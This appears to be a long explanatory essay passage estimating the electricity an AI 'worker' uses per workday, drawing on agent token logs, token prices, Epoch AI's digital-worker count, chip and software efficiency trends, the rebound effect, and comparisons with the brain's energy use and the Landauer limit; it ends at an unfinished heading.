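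The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026) covers eight weeks of Zeke Hausfather's work with AI agents. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Of those tokens, 96% were cached text and only 0.4% were new output. He estimates that this work used 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. The average was 3 kWh a day, including weekends, and the heaviest day used 11 kWh.

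In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) studied ten weeks of another engineer's work with Claude Code, which used 0.99 billion tokens, 95% of them cached. The existing estimator EcoLogits, which ignores input tokens, gave about 10 kWh, or 0.19 kWh per working day. Their own method, which adds the energy used to reread cached text, gave about 250 kWh, or 4.9 kWh per working day. Nobody has checked either method against a meter for conversations this long, and Vartziotis and colleagues place their own figure at or near the high end of what is plausible.

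Scaled up to a year, Hausfather's use comes to about 1,100 kWh and the other engineer's to 1,070 kWh on the higher estimate. These totals are close only by coincidence, because Hausfather's agents processed about four times as many tokens a week, while Vartziotis and colleagues assign nearly five times as much energy to each token. The logs record how many tokens an agent uses, but the energy per million tokens could be anything from 10 Wh (EcoLogits) to 250 Wh. Hausfather's estimate is 53 Wh.

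Several of these estimates also share a source. Hausfather used Couch's energy figures for one of his three methods, and Bahi's database draws on both men's results. *WFDB-x* (2026), an account of a 15-day software project on which Claude Opus 5.5 worked with 166 sub-agents, also uses Couch's figures because Anthropic publishes no energy figures per token.

A benchmark provides a check that doesn't depend on them. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. At the benchmark's slowest speed target, Nvidia reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for its GB300 system and 2,600 for the older H200. That is 16 watts per agent on the new system and 385 on the old one.

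Those figures cover only the graphics processors and their memory. Multiplied by 2.5, Epoch AI's factor to account for the rest of the data centre, they imply that an agent running for eight hours uses 0.3 kWh on a GB300 and 7.7 kWh on an H200. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test itself and warns that better software might improve the result. The figures from the logs fall between these two values, except for the EcoLogits estimate and Hausfather's heaviest day.

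A log records what the agents used but not how much of the engineer's job they did, so it isn't enough to work out how much electricity an AI worker uses. The energy per AI worker would be half the daily figure if the agents did two people's work in a day, and four times the daily figure if they did a quarter of one person's work.

### Working back from the price of tokens

An energy engineer tried to fill that gap with a model posted online in May 2026. It starts from the number of tokens needed for a workday-equivalent and uses their price to estimate the electricity:

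12 million tokens × $1.40 per million × 60% × 12% ÷ $0.06 per kWh ≈ 20 kWh

The tokens cost $16.80. Reported profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that about 60% of that, or roughly $10, pays for running the service. If electricity makes up 12% of the running cost, that is $1.21, which buys 20 kWh at a low Texas price.

The first version assumed 140 million tokens at $5 per million. With the other assumptions unchanged, that gives 840 kWh, about 42 times the revised estimate. The author lowered both numbers after a reader pointed to examples from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Its analysts had used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to build financial models, draw charts and turn spreadsheets into dashboards. The reader roughly estimated that eight hours of such work cost $7 to $30, which buys 7 to 30 million tokens at about $1 per million. The price per token was low because most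 of the tokens were cached.

Caching can cut energy use by as much as it cuts the price. *Compute as People* (Milkweed, 2025) cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research problems for eight hours and used about 29 million input tokens and half a million output tokens per run. At Couch's rates, each run would take 12 kWh if the model processed all the input afresh, but less than 3 kWh if 95% of the input came from the cache.

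Failed attempts raise the estimate. METR's task lengths are usually for tasks that a model completes half the time. If a failure uses as many tokens as a success, each accepted piece of work at that success rate takes, on average, twice as many tokens as a single attempt.

Harder work might need many more tokens. Companies probably automated spreadsheets and code early because they are easy to split into steps and check. Management or original research could require more context and more false starts, and the model's range goes up to 70 million tokens a day. Better AI models and cheap specialised ones could also reduce the number, and the range goes down to half a million.

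The 20 kWh estimate looks too high even if 12 million tokens is right. It implies 1.7 kWh per million tokens, about seven times the estimate by Vartziotis and colleagues and thirty times Hausfather's. Part of the excess comes from the electricity price used, 6 cents per kWh. One source for the 12% share puts the electricity cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $1.3 billion a year, or about 15 cents per kWh if it runs at full power. At that price, the estimate falls to 8 kWh.

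Company revenue gives another reason to doubt the model, which is based on the assumption that every dollar spent on tokens involves 1.2 kWh of electricity. Couch put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $10 billion in January 2026. At that rate, inference alone would use 12 TWh a year, or a steady 1.4 gigawatts. He said only that the company had more than one gigawatt of data-centre capacity in total, which also had to cover training and research. His estimate of about 75 Wh per dollar would mean 85 megawatts for inference, which may be too low. At the energy per token in Hausfather's and Vartziotis's studies, 12 million tokens would use between 0.6 and 3 kWh.

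### Counting OpenAI's digital workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates how many tokens OpenAI's computers could produce in a day and divides that by the number of tokens that would match a day of human work.

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, so these chips could process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on ChatGPT's message counts is about 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate, which combines the two methods, is 19 trillion.

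It also estimates the tokens in a human workday in two ways. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and at that rate OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may be worth less than a token of human thought. In METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A workday would then need 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers. The overall median estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

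The count applies only to tasks that AI could already do in 2025. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not do no matter how many tokens it used.

The article gives no figure for electricity, but another Epoch AI estimate puts the New Carlisle campus at 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a lower figure of about 0.7 kilowatts, but that probably covers only the chips.

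At 1.6 kilowatts each, OpenAI's 480,000 chips would draw about 750 megawatts, or 108 watts for each of the 7 million workers. Over 24 hours, that is 2.6 kWh per workday-equivalent. This figure ranges from 0.06 to 45 kWh across the confidence interval for the number of workers.

Milkweed makes a simpler estimate from the same kind of evidence. In METR's study, about $80 of tokens did work that would take a person 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of work. That was enough to rent an H100 for about half an hour, so the estimate equates an hour of expert labour with half an hour of H100 time. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, an eight-hour workday takes 6 kWh. This probably overestimates the electricity, because it treats the whole price of the tokens as the cost of computing.

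### A thousand copies of a brain-sized model

In *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, a LessWrong post, Jacob Cannell argues that about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 copies of an artificial neural network the size of a human brain. With cooling, they would draw around a megawatt, or one kilowatt per copy. Cannell calls this 100 times less efficient than the brain, which assumes that a brain runs on about 10 watts. His estimate doesn't depend on what current models can do.

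The copies come in thousands because of how ordinary chips work. A graphics processor has to fetch a model's connection strengths from memory at each step, but it can use each one for many copies in little extra time. A single copy would therefore need almost as much hardware as a thousand.

Cannell's figure is conditional on a discovery, because nobody yet knows how to build a network of that size that thinks like a person. It also depends on how much computation a brain performs. Epoch AI tried a brain-based count too, at 10^15 operations a second for each worker. On that basis OpenAI's chips would support only about 100,000 workers, at some 7.5 kilowatts each. (The article calls this 500 times fewer than its main estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

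Cannell put the cost of power and cooling at about $2,000 a year per agent, and said that energy would probably not be a tight economic constraint on early AGI. Some people have still read the one-kilowatt figure as evidence of a shortage.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives each estimate in the same two units. The last column averages the electricity for 250 workdays over the 8,760 hours in a year. The human figures include nights and days off, because people need food whether or not they are working.

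| Estimate | Source | kWh per workday-equivalent | Average watts over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | — | 0.7 | 20 |
| Human body | — | 3.5 | 100 |
| 12 million tokens, at the energy per token in two studies of logs | The Climate Brink; Vartziotis and colleagues | 0.6–3 | 18–86 |
| OpenAI's digital workers | Epoch AI | 2.6 (0.06–45) | 74 (2–1,300) |
| Half an H100-hour per hour of labour | Milkweed | 6 | 170 |
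| Brain-sized model, eight hours a day | Cannell | 8 | 230 |
| Price of tokens | May 2026 model | 20 | 575 |

Cannell's agent averages only 230 watts because it draws 1,000 watts for 2,000 hours a year. If it ran continuously, it would average 1,000 watts, but it would work more than four times as many hours as a human worker.

For tasks that AI can already do, the best-supported figure is a few kWh per workday. Averaged over 24 hours, that is about 100 watts, roughly what a human body uses and several times what a brain uses. Assuming one kilowatt around the clock would allow for tasks AI can't yet do to need ten times as much.

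### What counts as one worker

All these averages assume that many agents share the same hardware. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports that an agent running alone on a system used 63 times as much energy per output token as one on a fully loaded system. Even a single copy of Cannell's brain-sized model would use the whole megawatt. Unlike an economy with millions of AI workers, a laboratory with one experimental AGI could not keep its machines full.

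Doing the same work faster also takes more electricity. Artificial Analysis tests the same model at several speeds, and each system can serve fewer agents when each must respond faster. A company that wants a day's work done in an hour will therefore use more electricity for it than one that can wait until the next morning. Basing the estimate on a standard eight-hour day leaves out this difference.

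It also treats very different tasks as equal. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would take, but cannot do some other tasks at all. As AI takes on harder work, the average will change even if the chips stay the same.

Someone then has to check the result. When people do this, their time doesn't appear in the electricity figure, so the AI has replaced less than a full worker. When other agents do it, they use additional tokens, which are easy to miss. Vartziotis and colleagues found that Claude Code's main log recorded only the last call made by each sub-agent, which left out nine-tenths of the tokens used on delegated tasks. Correcting this raised their energy estimate by only 5%, because most of the sub-agents' calls went to a small model.

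### Training and research

The table's estimates for AI workers leave out the electricity used to build the models, except that the price-based estimate may include some of it, because prices may cover some development costs. Epoch AI estimates that 44% of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and the rest to training and experiments. If electricity use was split the same way, each kWh of AI work required nearly 1.3 kWh of development, which would raise the 2.6 kWh per workday to about 6 kWh.

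Inference uses around three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy, according to company figures cited in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Counting the rest would add about two-thirds to the energy used for inference. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* puts inference's share at the vast majority, so the addition may be smaller. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh for a single chatbot reply, including a share of development, which is a little under twice Bahi's figure for running the model alone.

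These ratios don't apply to every future AI worker, because inference energy grows with the number of workers but training energy need not. If a company ran ten times as many workers on the same models, the development energy per worker would fall by 90%. So far companies have used much of their extra computing to develop the next model, and an AGI economy might do the same. The electricity for that would depend on how much research companies chose to do, and it would be in addition to what the workers need.

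## How fast is the electricity per task falling on ordinary chips, and does total use fall with it?

A day of AI work takes a few kWh on the chips and models of 2025 and 2026. Both are improving, so the same work should need less electricity each year, but estimates of how much less vary widely. Leading chips do about 40% more arithmetic per unit of electricity each year. The IEA estimates that the electricity needed for a whole AI task falls tenfold each year, and most of the difference between the two rates comes from software.

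### Better chips

Engineers measure a chip's energy efficiency in operations per joule, which is the same as operations per second per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the best AI chips had doubled their efficiency about every two years. At their rated peaks, Nvidia's H100 did 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule and Meta's MTIA chip did 2.1 × 10^12. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a 2026 overview, still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips take almost seven years to become ten times as efficient.

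Part of the gain comes from smaller transistors, which need less charge to switch. Specialised circuits account for more of it. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to fetch and decode instructions, whereas the matrix units in an AI chip do hundreds of multiplications for each instruction.

Whole systems have improved at nearly the same rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of better chips. The leading systems' power needs doubled each year. Their computing therefore grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, mostly because operators used more electricity.

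The 40% annual trend probably understates the gain for AI workers. It covers only 16-bit arithmetic, and newer chips often run models using numbers that have fewer bits. Agents also depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which a count of operations does not measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. A 40% annual gain would take more than nine years to produce the 24-fold gap between the GB300 and the older H200 in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, though software may account for some of that gap.

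### Savings from software

According to the IEA's full report on energy and AI (2026), some of the largest reductions in energy per task come from software, often without new equipment.

Lowering numerical precision is one of the simpler ways to cut the electricity used per task. A model stores its parameters, the strengths of its connections, as numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits. Moving a number from memory often takes more energy than multiplying it, and an 8-bit number takes about half as much energy to move as a 16-bit one. Multiplying shorter numbers also takes less energy because the circuits are much smaller. Lower precision causes rounding error, which engineers limit by keeping the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

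Smaller models save electricity because a language model does about two operations per parameter for every token, so halving the parameters roughly halves the arithmetic. The IEA notes that small, specialised models increasingly match older and much larger ones, especially on narrow tasks. A large model can get a similar saving if it is sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of its parameters. A model that has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token does about 100 billion operations per token instead of 2 trillion, although the data centre still has to hold all trillion parameters in memory.

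Data centres already share each reading of a model from memory among many users' requests, as Cannell's thousand copies would. This is called batching. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) points out that a model usually takes more electricity per token on a desk than in a data centre, and batching is probably the main reason. Speculative decoding can give a single user some of the same benefit. A small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model reads its parameters once for several tokens. Caching also saves electricity in long conversations.

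Such methods have a lot of room to improve efficiency because chips in use do far less computation per joule than their ratings suggest. By Epoch AI's figures for a chatbot query, an H100 delivers about a twentieth of its rated operations per joule once its share of the electricity for the server and cooling is included.

Better training reduces electricity use mainly by making a smaller model good enough for the job. The IEA cites research finding that the training computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The gain in inference is likely to be smaller. Developers have usually enlarged a model and its training text together, so training computation grows roughly with the square of the model's size. A 2.8-fold saving in training then corresponds to a model about 1.7 times smaller, with a similar saving per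 token. Companies can use an even smaller model if they train it for longer or on the output of a larger one.

Chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and training by 1.7, which together give about 2.4. To reach tenfold, the other methods would have to add another factor of four every year. They may have done so recently, but several of them will run out. A company can move from 16 bits to 4 only once, and fuller batches stop helping when the chips are already busy. Chips and training could keep improving for longer, though physical limits must eventually stop the gains from chips.

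### Energy per task

The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year in recent years. That rate is very unlikely to apply to a typical chatbot reply. A reply now uses about a third of a watt-hour, so a tenfold fall each year would mean it used about 300 watt-hours in 2023. The highest estimate for a short reply in Bahi's collection dates from that year and is 3.3 watt-hours.

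The figure is more believable for a fixed task that smaller and smaller models can do to the same standard. But chatbot companies have raised the standard, using much of the saving to run better models.

Even so, simple text queries now use little electricity. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres already use. And if energy per task does fall tenfold a year, two years of progress would offset the hundredfold multiplier in the o3-based argument for a shortage.

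### The price of a fixed score

Energy data are scarce, but companies publish their prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), an Epoch AI report, measures how fast the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen since 2023 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology; FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; and a set of chess puzzles.

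The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year (0.53^4 is about 8%). Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, break this down into 7 to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16 to 19-fold for mathematics. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the cost on FrontierMath barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

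None of this measures energy. The price of a task also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit, and a company with generous investors can charge less than its costs. The May 2026 model converted price to electricity by assuming what share of the price goes on electricity and what a kWh costs. If both numbers stay the same, electricity per task falls as fast as the price, but they may well change. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. When that premium disappears, the price drops without saving any electricity.

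A long fall in price is still evidence of a large fall in energy. Suppose electricity made up 7% of the price in 2023, as in the May 2026 model, and the price then fell 13-fold a year for three years, or about 2,200-fold in total. Even if electricity had grown to 100% of the price by the end, the electricity per task would have fallen about 150-fold, or more than fivefold a year. This assumes that electricity prices stayed roughly constant and that companies charged at least enough to cover their electricity bills.

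### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

Roodman and Bye give the example of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 could do this in January 2025 at an average cost of $0.30 a question. (The date they give, 31 January, is when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

If electricity made up 7% of the price and cost 7 cents per kWh, the earlier answer would have used about 300 watt-hours and the later one 0.4. The later figure is close to estimates for an ordinary chatbot reply. The earlier figure looks much too high, because Bahi's range for a reasoning model's answer ends at 34 watt-hours. If the earlier answer used 34 watt-hours, the energy per answer still fell about 80-fold in a year and a half. In that case, most of the remaining ninefold drop in price came from costs other than electricity,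 or from profit.

The same trends suggest roughly how far the cost of matching o3's result on the original ARC-AGI puzzles has fallen. In late 2024, a score of 75% cost about $200 a task. Two years of decline at the rate for game puzzles would bring that down to between $2 and $4, less than the $5 or so that ARC Prize said it could pay a person. This is an extrapolation from other tests, and the FrontierMath prices show that a single benchmark can depart from the trend for a year or more.

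### The price of finished work

A different way of measuring prices gives a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and used benchmark scores to adjust them for quality. Over 2025 and 2026, the adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving each year. The unadjusted price fell by only about 10% a year.

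Much of the difference from Epoch AI's result probably comes from which models each index includes. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that a careful buyer would no longer choose. Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the decline.

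Zhu's most important finding for electricity is that the price per completed task stopped falling. Tokens got cheaper, but reasoning models used so many more of them that buyers paid about as much per task as before. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected something similar, arguing that the cost of real work also includes retries, checking and a person's approval.

| Measure | Improvement per year |
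|---|---|
| Operations per joule, leading chips (Epoch AI) | 1.4-fold |
| Computing per watt, AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | 1.34-fold |
| Training computation for fixed performance (IEA) | 2.8-fold |
| Energy per AI task (IEA) | at least 10-fold |
| Lowest price of a fixed benchmark score (Roodman) | 13-fold |
| Token prices adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2.1-fold |
| Price per completed task (Zhu) | none recently |

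Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* offers a way to reconcile the last rows. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has made new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. Harder tasks often need more steps, which the company has to pay for every time the model does the task. But once a model can do a given task, the cost of doing it falls quickly.

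An AGI economy would probably go through both stages. The first AI able to do a difficult job might use a great deal of electricity, and an estimate based on that model would make a shortage look likely. But a human job changes less than the hardest tasks the newest models can do, so later models should do the same job with much less electricity. Nobody can tell from these trends how much electricity the first stage will use, or whether the amount needed per job will then fall by closer to twofold or tenfold a year.

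### The rebound effect

Cheaper work tends to attract more buyers. Economists call this the rebound effect, and when the extra use is larger than the saving they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Suppose the electricity per task falls to a tenth:

5 times as many tasks × 1/10 of the electricity each = 0.5 times the electricity

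15 times as many tasks × 1/10 of the electricity each = 1.5 times the electricity

Total use falls by half in the first case and rises by half in the second. Buyers respond to price rather than electricity use, so the size of the rebound depends on how much of the saving companies pass on. More capable models also increase demand, even when the price stays the same. This increase isn't strictly a rebound, but electricity statistics can't separate it from one.

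### AI in a model of the American economy

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a paper for a workshop on life after AGI at the machine-learning conference ICLR, explores the question up to 2050. It uses the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates energy markets, land use and emissions together. GCAM normally has no separate AI sector, so the paper adds one for the United States. The sector's electricity use is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation.

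In the baseline, demand for AI computing rises by about 2.5% for each 1% rise in national income (the income elasticity) and by about 0.7% for each 1% fall in price (the price elasticity). The baseline also keeps the energy per operation fixed. American AI data centres then use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity.

Changing the price elasticity to 0.2 or 1.2 moved electricity demand by no more than 5%. Changing the income elasticity had a far larger effect, lowering demand by 56% at 1.6 and raising it by 146% at 3.5. Use in 2050 would then be around 370 TWh at the lower value and 2,000 TWh at the higher.

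The paper then models two scenarios in which efficiency improves. In the "rapid" scenario, performance per unit of energy doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 and then levels off. In the "slow" scenario, it improves by roughly 180% a decade. Both reduce electricity use below the baseline, and the rapid scenario reduces it so far that the paper calls the result implausible and treats it as a stress test. Growth in demand can still exceed the savings, but in the rapid scenario only if income elasticity is very high.

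The result depends on a surprisingly slow rise in demand. With energy per operation fixed, growth from 420 TWh in 2030 to 830 TWh in 2050 means that the amount of AI computing only doubles in 20 years, whereas the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. The rapid scenario looks implausible because of this slow growth, not because of its efficiency gains. Those are about 34% a year, slightly slower than the 40% Epoch AI has measured for chips and far slower than the IEA's tenfold figure.

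The small effect of price is also not very reassuring, because the paper tests the price elasticity while holding energy per operation fixed. The price of AI computing therefore probably changes very little, so the elasticity hardly affects the result. If prices fell tenfold, the same range of elasticities would matter a great deal. An elasticity of 0.7 would give about five times as many tasks and one of 1.2 about sixteen times as many, almost exactly the two cases in the calculation above. The paper is right that total use depends on how efficiency and demand develop together, but its numbers are a weak guide to an economy in which AI takes over most work.

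### What happened in 2025

So far, demand has grown faster than efficiency. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. The world's total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In its full report, the IEA expects these centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their 2025 use. That implies they used at most 155 TWh in 2025, which is near the bottom of the range worked out earlier and about 50 TWh more than in 2024.

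If energy per task really fell tenfold that year, a 50% rise in electricity would have powered 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. The large AI companies reported that their active users tripled and their revenue rose fivefold. By those figures, electricity per user fell by half and electricity per dollar of revenue fell by 70%. These comparisons are rough, because AI-focused centres also train models and serve other companies, but they suggest that most of the efficiency gain went into doing more or harder work per user instead of reducing electricity use.

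While chips are scarce, cutting the energy per task will almost certainly not reduce total electricity use. When customers are waiting for computing, a company that halves the energy per task can use the freed chips to serve someone else, and its data centre draws about as much power as before. Electricity use falls only if companies leave chips idle, run them at lower power, or replace them with fewer or more efficient ones. The IEA therefore bases its forecasts on server shipments rather than on the tasks people will request.

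In one IEA scenario, efficiency reduces total electricity use through smaller models and more computing on users' own devices. The scenario assumes that demand for AI follows the same path as in the central projection, which rules out a rebound.

Electricity use per worker matters more than total use in determining how many AI workers a given supply could power. If AI-focused centres use 50% more electricity to do 15 times as much work, each unit of electricity supports ten times as much work as before. People may well buy even more AI work, and total use may keep rising for years, but that would not mean the supply was too small to power the first AI workers.

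## How efficient is the human brain, and how close to physical limits could computers come?

The electricity needed for a given task cannot keep falling forever. The usual comparison for how far it could fall is the human brain, which does human-level work on about 20 watts. That is a fiftieth of the kilowatt that present world generation could supply to each of 3.6 billion AI workers. Such efficiency is therefore physically possible, but chips may not be able to reach it. To judge whether they could, we need to know how much computation the brain does and how much physics allows a chip to do with the same power.

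### Counting the brain's operations

Neurons communicate by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which travel across synapses to other neurons. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, asked how many arithmetic operations a second would be enough to do everything the brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and put most weight on a count of those spikes:

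10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each spike on the next neuron, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He gets the same range for determining when the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons fire, allowing 100 to a million operations a second per neuron. He thinks learning probably fits within that range too. Other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical messages, may matter to thought, but he doubts they add much computation.

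Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of 10^20 to 10^21 is therefore near the top of what he considers plausible. Carlsmith agrees that simulating a brain in the extreme biological detail that Stiefel and Coggan assume would take enormous computing power. But he argues that a detail inside a cell matters to the brain's work only if it changes the signals the cell sends.

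Carlsmith also tried scaling up from software that does part of the brain's job. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 operations per picture, so it needs 10^10 a second to keep up with a person recognising ten pictures a second. To scale this up, he had to guess how much of the brain the task occupies and how far the network falls short of human vision. His guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 operations a second for the whole brain, almost the same range as before. Estimates based on networks that imitate the retina range from 10^16 to 10^20, but he gives them little weight.

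Cannell also starts from synapses, estimating that the brain has about 2 × 10^14 of them and that each is active about once every two seconds. That makes about 10^14 synaptic events a second. He equates each event with one multiplication or a small handful of operations, which gives a total between 10^14 and 10^15 operations a second. The agreement with Carlsmith only mildly supports 10^15, because Cannell cites Carlsmith's report and both rely on similar measurements of how often neurons fire.

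At 10^15 operations a second and 20 watts, a brain does 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. An H100 is rated at 1.4 × 10^12, about 1/36 as many. If leading chips have kept improving by 40% a year since the H100 came out in 2022, they now do about 5 × 10^12, and the gap is about tenfold. In practice the gap is wider, because chips in use fall far short of their rated efficiency.

This comparison depends on the brain estimate. An H100's rated efficiency is almost three times the brain's at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 operations a second, but at the top the brain is about 3,600 times as efficient as the chip. The operations also differ in precision. The H100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while Cannell cites measurements suggesting that synapses store about 5 bits each. Chips do more operations per joule on shorter numbers, so on arithmetic alone the newest chips may be within a factor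 of a few of the brain's efficiency.

### The Landauer limit

A more general limit comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit:

minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Before erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, but afterwards it has one fixed value, so the computer has fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states of the computer and its surroundings to shrink, so the surroundings must make up the difference by absorbing heat. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits constantly. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum loses the information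 about what the two numbers were.

Current chips are far from this limit. One 16-bit operation on an H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules, enough to erase 250 million bits at the Landauer minimum. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith treats this as a loose upper bound on the operations needed to match a brain. The bound falls to about 10^19 operations a second if each operation erases as many bits as a current multiplier circuit does. He does not consider it conclusive, because the brain's operations need not resemble a chip's.

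### Why real devices need more

One reason is reliability. Heat makes electrons jostle at random, which can flip a bit stored with too little energy. According to Cannell, a bit held with 0.02 electronvolts (eV, each 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), roughly the Landauer minimum, is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it is wrong about 1% of the time, and he estimates that high reliability takes around 1 eV, more than 50 times the minimum.

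Faster switching uses more energy per operation. A chip that switches more than a billion times a second charges and discharges its transistors abruptly, and nearly all the stored energy turns to heat. Charging them gradually wastes less energy but takes longer.

The largest cost is usually moving data. A wire has capacitance, which means that charge has to flow in before its voltage rises and out again before it falls. The energy this takes is proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. Transistors have shrunk for decades, but the capacitance of a centimetre of chip wiring has hardly changed. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found the same value, about 2 picofarads per centimetre, in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. (CMOS is the transistor design used in nearly all digital chips.)

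They list typical energy costs in femtojoules, which are 10^-15 joules:

| Step | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from a separate memory chip | about 5,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times the energy of an arithmetic operation. Batching saves so much electricity because it reads each number once and uses it for many operations.

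### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Cannell argues that the brain has little room for improvement, at least as a computer built from ordinary, heat-producing parts. He adds up the minimum energy needed by the brain's wiring and synapses.

He models a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long. Each tile has to dissipate the energy of one reliable bit when it passes a bit on. Sending one bit one millimetre therefore takes about 100 femtojoules, or 10 with a lower voltage and elaborate error correction. His figures imply that a brain contains about a billion metres of nerve fibre. If each stretch carries 10 bits a second, the wiring needs around a watt.

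Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses perform the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication. A synapse works with analog signals, in which the strength of a current stands for a number. Random noise limits the precision, so an 8-bit result takes around 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 eV each. Over all the brain's synapses, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. Adding the wiring brings the minimum to a watt or two. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts and concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its size. A smaller brain with shorter wires could in principle be more efficient, but it would be harder to cool.

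He thinks the same energy budget explains why the brain is slow. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and a brain running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts.

Cannell concludes that if the brain is close to the best that ordinary physics allows, a machine with the same efficiency will have to resemble it, especially by keeping memory and computation together. By his figures for wire energy, a graphics processor that read every connection of a brain-sized network from memory 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts just to move the data. A brain stores each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, which Cannell calls a roughly 10,000-fold advantage. But that comparison assumes the processor reads the whole network for a single agent, while his estimate of one kilowatt per agent assumes that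 a thousand agents share each reading.

### The reply and the prize

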